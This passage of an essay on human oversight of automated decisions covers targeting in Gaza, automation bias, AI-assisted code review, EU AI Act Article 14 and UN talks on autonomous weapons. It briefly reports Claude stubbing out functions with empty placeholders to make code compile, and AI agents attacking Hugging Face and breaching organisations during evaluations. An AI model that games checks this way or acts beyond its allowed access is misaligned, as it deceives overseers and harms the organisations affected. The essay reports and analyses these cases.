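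*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because a directive sets out what analysts must do, while the sources described what they did in the early weeks of a war.

If the sources are right, the check did almost nothing to catch the machine's errors. With 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would be there by mistake, and confirming that a target is male would find only the women among them. To identify the men listed by mistake, an officer would need evidence about what each man had done, which takes much longer than 20 seconds to read.

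Even with 37,000 names on the list, however, the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each. One officer working at that speed would finish in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes per name, the work would take about 12,300 hours, or about 15 eight-hour days for a hundred officers. An army at war might not want to spare the officers or wait that long, but that is a decision about priorities. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes how rapid target generation creates a need for rapid authorisation, but commanders create that need when they decide to use targets as fast as software produces them.

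According to the sources, their superiors made most of the choice. They had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to find out why the software had chosen a person. The sources also said the army had decided beforehand to accept as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, but the army says it assesses the expected harm for each target individually. If the army did set such a limit, whoever set it made most of the decision and left very little to the officer who had 20 seconds.

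### Do people accept what the machine recommends?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Experiments can show how common it is, because researchers can give some people good advice and others bad advice. This is harder to learn from accident reports, since investigators rarely know what the operator would have done alone.

The largest study of automation bias in national security is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries with varying levels of AI industry to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their minds. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied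 on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and more confident descriptions of the adviser also affected how often people switched. Because this was a survey, misidentifying an aircraft had no real consequences.

Soldiers may behave differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point, where the army trains future officers, with the general public. The military group was better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on the bias in a military population, and suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce it. That is encouraging, but the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the system. The paper also accepts that flawed use of AI may come from decisions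 high up in a military organisation, which is much closer to what the sources on Lavender described. In that case, an operator's resistance to the bias would not prevent the flawed use.

People need more time to make a real decision in many of these settings, but more time doesn't guarantee one. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each taken 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% for their diagnoses, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, but the bad advice made the doctors considerably less accurate, even though they had training and an average of twelve and a half minutes a case.

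### Twice as many changes to review

Programmers normally submit each change to a shared program as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before anyone *merges* it (adds it to the main version). Because the software records every step, researchers can measure how human review changes when AI multiplies the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of that increase would have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer before and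 after adopting AI with colleagues in the same months, and estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. They found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

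| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. On the same scale, the number with written comments from a person rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more substantive reviewing. The number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

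None of this visibly damaged the software. The share of requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss security holes and code that nobody can maintain later. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. They also studied a nearly ideal case, with unlimited tools and many new code repositories, and developers decided for themselves when to start using AI.

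Wider data show the same trend, with some exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change, whether or not AI had written it. Changes made with AI typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than other changes. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its output. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially heavy AI use, the share of changes that reviewers looked at fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%. In repositories active throughout the period, it fell only to 40%.

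In open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of a project had such requests merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged them faster. A plausible explanation is that reviewers look harder when they know the author is an AI, but assume that a colleague who submits AI's work under her own name has read it.

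### A million lines in eleven days

Reviewers at that company could, in principle, still have read everything. Nobody could have done that when Jarred Sumner set out in May 2026 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically prevents certain memory errors. Bun is a program Sumner created to run JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he did the translation in 11 days with about 64 copies of Claude working at a time.

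The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. A person reading ten hours a day would have had to read 81 lines a minute to finish it in 11 days. The finished change added more than a million lines, and at its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year to do the same work.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite. It was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions and show where their behaviour differed. On one platform, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner watched the process and changed its rules when something went wrong. For example, when asked to make the code compile, Claude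 began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject work that needed a long comment to justify it. He merged the result on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that none had been skipped.

Sumner still read the translation guide and "a lot of the code" alongside the original, even with tests in place. But he had shifted most of his judgement from individual lines to the standard they had to meet. This form of prior authorisation works unusually well because a test, unlike a tired reviewer, gives the same result at any speed.

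It still let some mistakes through. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all since fixed. In one, Claude had left a placeholder that cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests passed, the AI reviewers did not stop it, and real projects then hit the limit. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes. He is an Anthropic employee describing work done with an unreleased Anthropic model. But Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic is running the new Bun on customers' machines.

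The method depended on already having a correct answer to compare with. The team had spent five years building Bun and writing down how it should behave, and a translation is supposed to keep that behavior the same. Somebody adding a new feature has to decide what it should do, and no existing test can settle that. If the same AI writes the feature and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Sumner also had plenty of time to reverse the change, because merging the code did not release it, he put out a trial version first, and users could keep the old one.

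### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics has a stricter substitute for reading. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public, along with an announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician who took a week to referee each manuscript would need almost 14 years, working every week of the year.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a small program to check every step. A proof is stronger than a test suite because it covers every case included in the theorem, not just particular ones. The check works the same way no matter who wrote the proof or how quickly. OpenAI cautions that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians know which results to examine most closely.

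People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no such primes, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A mistaken definition can make an impressive result just as meaningless. But reading 722 statements takes weeks rather than years, and mathematicians are good at it. People also have to decide which results matter, and the checking program can't help with that.

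Most decisions that officials review have no formal definition of a correct answer. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a benefit claim deserving or a person a lawful target. People can supervise an enormous volume of work if they can agree on a precise standard beforehand, but otherwise somebody has to look at the cases.

### Acts that never reach a reviewer

All of this assumes that a person gets to review the action at all. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in evaluations dating back to April, at least three months earlier.

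### Rules that legitimise what nobody oversees

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human overseer. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and thinks they can make matters worse. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, such as spotting and overriding a faulty recommendation. Green argues that the policies still make it look as if someone is in control, so agencies adopt software they would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. When the software harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

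Time pressure is part of the problem. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) relays Green's comment to the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. An official with 2,000 benefit applications to review in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. She can refuse any of them, but the applicants she approves can't tell from her signature whether anyone read their applications.

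Green would move the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it before the agency adopted the software. This works well for fast software because people deliberate before it runs, but less well for software that changes every few months, since the agency would have to repeat its experiments for each version or rely on evidence about an old one.

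### Reviewing less, but better

Many engineers would accept much of Green's evidence and conclude that overseers need a better-designed job. The simplest change is to have them review fewer cases more thoroughly. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 1,000 decisions, ten of which are wrong. If she reviews them all, she has 29 seconds for each and might catch one error in five, or two in total. If she reviews only 50, she has nearly ten minutes for each and might catch nine in ten of the errors among them.

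Whether she finds more in total depends on how she picks the 50. A random sample would contain half an error on average, so she would usually find none. If a risk score put six of the ten errors in her pile, she would find five or six. In general, selective review finds more errors when

s × d > q

where s is the share of all errors that end up in the selected pile, d is the share she spots with careful study and q is the share she spots at a glance. With these invented figures, s has to be above 22%. She also needs some random checks, because they are the only way to find out what the score is missing.

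Whoever writes the risk score decides which cases the reviewer never sees, a problem familiar from the study of power. If the system under review also selects the cases, a fault that makes it wrong may also make it confident. The reviewer will then see the cases where the system was uncertain and miss those where it was confidently wrong. He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of which code people have stopped reading. A public body could publish both kinds of information about its decisions, so that people would at least know which ones nobody examines.

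Better interfaces can also make people think before they agree. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants. Some designs made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's, or wait for its recommendation. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown an explanation. But users liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation that wants fast approvals and contented staff will be tempted to remove them.

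Airports directly measure screeners' attention with X-ray software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag. Supervisors can then see how often each screener catches it. An agency could similarly plant wrong recommendations among an overseer's cases and remove them before anyone acted on them. The results would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for. If overseers missed most of the planted errors, the agency could no longer claim that they were in control.

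### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal requirement for a human overseer. From December 2027, Article 14 will require developers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer builds some of them into the system, and the organisation using it must carry out others.

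The overseer must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

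Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anybody acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate, and those authorities are the most likely to use such systems. The Act excludes military systems, so Article 14 would not have covered the Patriot missile system or Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. Diplomats are negotiating separately over human control of weapons.

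The Article addresses automation bias, the problem that the experiments found, but requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of it. That may not be enough, since the Pakistani doctors still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. The Article also sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of cases. The official with 14 seconds for each application might have an excellent manual, a working override and a stop button, but still too little time to consider it.

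A court could reasonably hold that nobody oversees 2,000 cases a day "effectively". Article 26 strengthens that argument because it requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need. Support arguably includes enough time. No court has had to rule on this yet because the duties have not taken effect.

The Act goes part of the way towards Green's proposal. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, describe how human oversight will work and notify a regulator of the result. They don't have to show that their overseers catch errors, and the people whose applications the software will handle have no vote on whether to adopt it.

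## What does "meaningful human control" require of weapons?

The main talks on human control of weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its members have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. After launching such a weapon, a commander controls it mainly through limits she set beforehand, so much of the debate is about which limits amount to control.

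### The phrase and its American rival

Article 36, a small British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The group is named after a treaty rule that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It asked the British government to commit to such control over *individual attacks*, and that November it set out three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack must know about the target area, the reasons for choosing a target and the likely effects. A person must take a positive step to start the attack, and those responsible must answer for the result.

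The words "individual attacks" are important because a general who releases robots for a month-long campaign has taken a positive step, but nobody is then judging particular attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added in a 2016 briefing for Article 36 that people must be able to act and intervene in time. Philosophers have since proposed their own conditions, called tracking and tracing.

The American formula is slightly older. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires developers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told the Geneva talks in 2018 that no single level is appropriate for every weapon. It also said that judgement doesn't require manual control, since a commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and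 why to use the weapon.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with its commander's intentions, or otherwise to stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent.

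Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz tried to define the campaigners' phrase in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). In their account, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been tested and the operators properly trained. Scharre and Horowitz warned against a standard so strict that familiar weapons would fail it, since bomber crews in the Second World War often had only a rough idea of what they would hit. The comparison is fair but leaves out how long each weapon takes to strike. A bomb dropped from 7,000 metres lands within a minute, so the crew's information hardly has time to go out of date, whereas an autonomous weapon may search for hours.

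A state that accepts Article 36's wording promises that a person will judge each attack, and other states could dispute whether that person's control was meaningful. The American wording commits the United States to building weapons that allow whatever judgement it considers appropriate. The Pentagon can also rewrite that wording without other states' consent, because it is national policy. Still, the directive specifies which officials must approve a weapon and which tests it must pass, while Article 36's wording includes neither requirement.

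### The clauses that bear on time

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) tried to agree on the elements of a future international instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft throughout the talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves the degree and timing of control to the circumstances. It then lists measures that states "should" take, a weaker word than "must".

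The broadest measure is that the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects. They can do this by limiting what types of target the weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. A related measure confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and allows it to attack only military objects.

States should also ensure that the weapon can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at a January meeting objected to the word "significantly", which could allow changes that a state considers minor.

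Finally, operators should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. Because of that "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall would comply as long as it eventually switched itself off, even though nobody could respond to anything that happened before then.

None of these clauses contains a number. That is reasonable, because a limit suited to a ship's gun would make no sense for a drone. But a state could limit its weapons to six months and 10,000 square kilometres and claim to have restricted both duration and area. To object, another state would have to argue that nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects over so long a period and so large an area.

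### What the group cut before it agreed

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026 and reminded delegates that they had a day and a half left, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the 128 states reached consensus during the night of 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, delegates praised the result and listed the concessions made to reach it. The table draws on their speeches in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, and on two earlier accounts.

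| Provision in earlier drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Delegates now speak of "control and human judgment" |
| No significant change of mission without a person | Dropped, according to Norway and France |
| Ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Dropped, according to Brazil and the Red Cross |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Dropped, according to Brazil, Ireland and Norway |
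| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Dropped, according to Ireland |
| Limits on making and stockpiling unlawful weapons | The chair removed them on 3 September |
| Restriction to military objects | Missing since July, according to the Red Cross |

None of the speakers listed the limits on duration, area and number of engagements, or the clause on deactivation, among the losses. Italy thought the report contained measures that give practical effect to human judgement and control. But Panama regretted that some guidance on applying them in practice had gone, and the Red Cross complained that the report repeats general principles without turning them into specific operational guidance. Some measures clearly survived, but the December wording may not have.

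The rule against changes of mission seems to have been dropped very late. On 4 September, hours before adoption, Turkey's delegate was still explaining how her government understood it, according to a United Nations transcript. Norway explained that the requirement for human authorisation had not reached "sufficient maturity in time". Austria more bluntly blamed a few delegations for fundamental changes at the last minute.

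This is probably the most serious loss for anyone who wants to control fast weapons through limits set beforehand. Authorising an attack in advance protects a commander's choice only if the weapon can't change those limits. Existing humanitarian law still forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it has no specific rule against a weapon enlarging its own search area.

The new formula, "control and human judgment", is also looser than it looks, because "human" strictly applies only to "judgment". A government could argue that software exercises the control, and Italy described both control and judgment as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". "Meaningful" had dropped out of the official formula earlier. During the final session, campaigners held an event whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

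In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". In it, states agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon and recognised that people have to exercise control and judgement for such a weapon to be used lawfully. The group had long failed to reach agreement on either point.

### Thirty minutes, four square kilometres, three strikes

Under limits like the December ones, an officer might, for example, send an armed drone to look for enemy artillery in a square two kilometres on each side. The drone could search for up to 30 minutes and strike at most three times.

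Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how she describes the target. Under the understanding that in den Bosch read into the record on 4 September, a system that picks its own targets from a class, such as artillery, is not excluded from the definition. A particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves is treated differently. She chooses the target if she finds one battery on video and orders the drone to destroy it, but the drone chooses if she orders it to destroy any artillery it finds.

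Suppose the officer gives the second order, and the square contains twelve vehicles that match the drone's description of artillery. Ten are guns and two are civilian lorries. The officer has chosen the type of target, the area, the half-hour window and the maximum number of strikes. The drone selects which vehicles to hit, in what order and when, and there are 220 possible sets of three. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where".

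If the drone picks at random among the twelve, it has a 45% chance of hitting at least one lorry. With ten strikes instead of three, the chance would be over 98%. The cap on engagements therefore considerably limits the harm from a mistake, though it doesn't make any single strike more accurate.

Limits on area and duration keep the officer's information fresh. Suppose she checks the square before launch and sees no civilian traffic, but civilian vehicles then arrive at an average rate of r per square kilometre per minute. Over an area A and a time T, she should expect

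N = r × A × T

vehicles that she knew nothing about. If r is 0.025, then N is 3 for the whole mission. If the arrivals are random and independent, the chance that none turns up is e⁻³, or about 5%. With a five-minute mission, N would be 0.5 and the chance would rise to 61%. She could get the same improvement by keeping the half-hour and shrinking the square to two-thirds of a square kilometre.

Suppose an observer sees a bus drive in. Reporting it and getting a stop order to the drone takes 90 seconds, and the drone strikes 20 seconds after it selects a target. If the drone selects the bus at once, the order arrives 70 seconds too late. If it spends two minutes on something else first, the officer can still stop it. Whether the deactivation is "timely" thus depends on what the drone does next, unless the designer makes it wait at least 90 seconds between selecting a target and striking it.

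The missing rule on changes of mission would matter if the drone found nothing for 25 minutes and its software then accepted an 80% match with its description of artillery instead of 90%. The drone would stay within the square, the half-hour and the three strikes, but it could attack vehicles that the officer's settings had excluded. She would probably care more about that than about the drone straying 50 metres over the boundary. The December draft did not define a "significant" change, so even that text might not have prevented the lower threshold.

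In an empty desert, the officer has decided everything important even though the drone selects the targets, because she may lawfully attack any of the guns and doesn't mind which ones it destroys. In a town, one gun may stand beside a school. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and someone has to weigh the two for that gun at the time of the attack. The same three limits can therefore give her control in the desert but very little in the town. This is a good argument for the word "context-appropriate", provided that somebody other than the attacking army can question the army's judgement of the context.

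The limits also apply to each drone separately. If the army launches 500 drones with identical orders, they may strike 1,500 times in half an hour, much as the purchasing agents in the earlier example signed 400 contracts that were each within their limit. A commander who wants to decide the scale of an attack needs a limit that covers the whole force.

### The Review Conference

The CCW's members began a Review Conference on 16 November 2026. These conferences take place every five years and can start negotiations on a new protocol. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with the support of 163 states. The conference ran past its last day and ended in the early hours of 21 November. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that the experts received a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies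 to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate for a binding treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a weapon could attack people by itself without a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This is largely because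 other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon arrives, as when a bus that carried troops in the morning returns to ordinary use.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people, as well as any that people cannot meaningfully control. In a March statement to the experts, Stop Killer Robots (2026) treated users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key part of control and said that nobody can be meaningfully responsible without it. The coalition called the November result a "watered-down mandate".

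The American delegation praised the September report for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law. The delegation wanted further work on how existing rules apply, when modified weapons need a new review and what states do in practice. It asked for several years for this work and more meetings each year. It said the aim was to help states comply with their existing obligations. A News and Yeni Şafak report that the United States opposed binding rules.

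Russia agrees that human control helps to ensure compliance, but it would leave the "specific forms and methods of such control" to each state. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays The Guardian's reporting, describes Russia as drawing out the talks to prevent agreement on stricter limits.

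Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It does not read the phrase as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It wants machines to be free to act within mission parameters that a person has authorised, including to navigate and protect themselves. It also opposes treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey's reading would permit the officer's drone, but it leaves unclear whether a strike on a vehicle that is jamming the drone would count as one of her three.

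All five accept that people must have some control over these weapons, but they disagree about who may judge whether a state has enough. Russia's view is that each state judges itself. If a government chooses its own method of control, other states would struggle to show that it had broken its promise. A treaty would at least give them a common text to hold it to, although the CCW has no court and enforcement would be weak.

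Delay also affects the outcome. Before the conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice", in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Once armies have bought these weapons in large numbers and built their training around them, a ban will be much harder to achieve, so the manufacturers and general staffs that move first will have partly decided the outcome. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can prolong the delay. By Stop Killer Robots' count, more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty at the conference.

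Singapore has given the best argument for patience. Its delegate doubted that a binding treaty would be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Campaigners can point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW in about a year. Many countries gave up their mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. The CCW has sometimes acted early. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had come to rely on them.

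### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Soldiers have a strong reason to want machines that act without waiting for approval. Digital Watch's summary of a 2025 discussion, *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes it as the need to respond to "high-velocity, large-scale attacks". A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second may appear over a ship's radar horizon about 28 kilometres away, which gives the crew roughly 90 seconds. A missile nearly three times as fast leaves about half a minute. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres arrives in about a third of a second.

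Navies and armies dealt with this problem decades ago by automating some defensive weapons. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, aim and fire without an order. Trophy, an Israeli system, protects tanks in much the same way. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such weapons. Directive 3000.09 exempts many of them from its senior review, provided that operators supervise them and that they defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases by attacking equipment rather than people.

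A large group of attackers can overwhelm a crew even when each one is slow. If 50 drones reach a base within a minute, an operator who has to approve every shot gets 1.2 seconds for each. Radio jamming can also prevent approval, because a pilot who loses contact with the aircraft can't approve anything. In Ukraine, developers have responded to jamming with software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target its pilot has already chosen.

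An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles hardly takes a decision away from a ship's captain, because letting a missile hit was never an acceptable option. She decides when to switch the gun on and can switch it off. The gun also works close to the ship, for seconds at a time, against targets that few civilian vehicles resemble. It would easily meet most of the December limits.

Identification can still go wrong. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse a missile. Some rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 could have refused to fire, but had too little time or information to make that decision well.

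A drone that hunts artillery has much less need for speed. A gun crew may drive off a few minutes after firing, so waiting for approval can mean losing the target, but that is far less serious than losing a ship. A commander with a working radio link can often take 90 seconds to look at a picture while the drone circles. The strongest argument for automatic fire applies to the weapons that need the least freedom to choose targets, and a government should not extend it to every weapon that would benefit from being faster.

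### Flash war

Scharre accepts much of this case but worries about what happens when both sides have fast weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), he warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Opposing machines could react to each other and escalate before leaders understand what is happening. Each side can test its own weapons but not how they will behave against the enemy's, because both keep their software secret. Stock exchanges can stop trading when algorithms run out of control, but no authority above two enemies can halt their weapons.

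In a harmless case from 2011, two booksellers' software raised the price of a textbook about flies to a level neither seller had chosen. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the only two new copies on Amazon cost more than a million dollars each. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's, perhaps because that seller did not have the book and would have to buy the rival copy to fill an order. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened.

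Weapons could escalate in the same way. Suppose two forces have systems that answer every attack ten seconds later with 1.5 times as many weapons. If one side fires a single shot, the tenth reply comes 100 seconds later and uses about 58 weapons. A general on either side might have approved the rule as a firm but moderate response. If a sensor error caused the original shot, nobody will have had time to find out.

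Evidence from real wars is lacking. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A game played by experts can show how such escalation might happen, but it provides little evidence of how likely it is.

War is also slower than trading in most respects. Drones have to fly to their targets and ships run out of missiles, which gives people pauses that a stock market doesn't have. What the automatic weapons fire at matters even more. A Phalanx shoots at the incoming missile and not at the ship that launched it, so two fleets armed only with such guns could not escalate by themselves. The danger begins when a government lets machines shoot back at the attacker. Cyberattacks are more worrying, because software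 can retaliate across the world in seconds and seldom has to stop for lack of supplies.

One side could limit its own part in an escalating exchange by capping its weapons' engagements, even if the other side did not. If each system may retaliate three times and must then wait for a person, that side stops escalating after the third reply. But an admiral will hesitate to accept a weapon that stops firing after three shots while the enemy's continues, and she can't inspect the enemy's software to see whether it has a similar cap. States could agree on caps, but verifying them would be hard because a software update can remove one overnight.

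In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even so, leaders might have to make that decision within minutes, in a war that neither president had decided to start.

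## Does human control of each system give the public a say in the direction?

The Geneva talks concern how a commander controls a weapon, not whether her country should be fighting. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" into a general theory that also applies to cars and other civilian machines. They asked how a person must be connected to a machine to be responsible for what it does. That is a separate question from whether the people affected by the machine had any part in choosing its purpose.

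### Control from a distance

The theory comes from the debate about free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when they have *guidance control* over it. The mental process behind the action has to respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason would usually have led the person to act differently. An agoraphobic who sees someone hurt in the street may fail this condition, because he knows he should help but can't go outside. The process must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing. Somebody who decides by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

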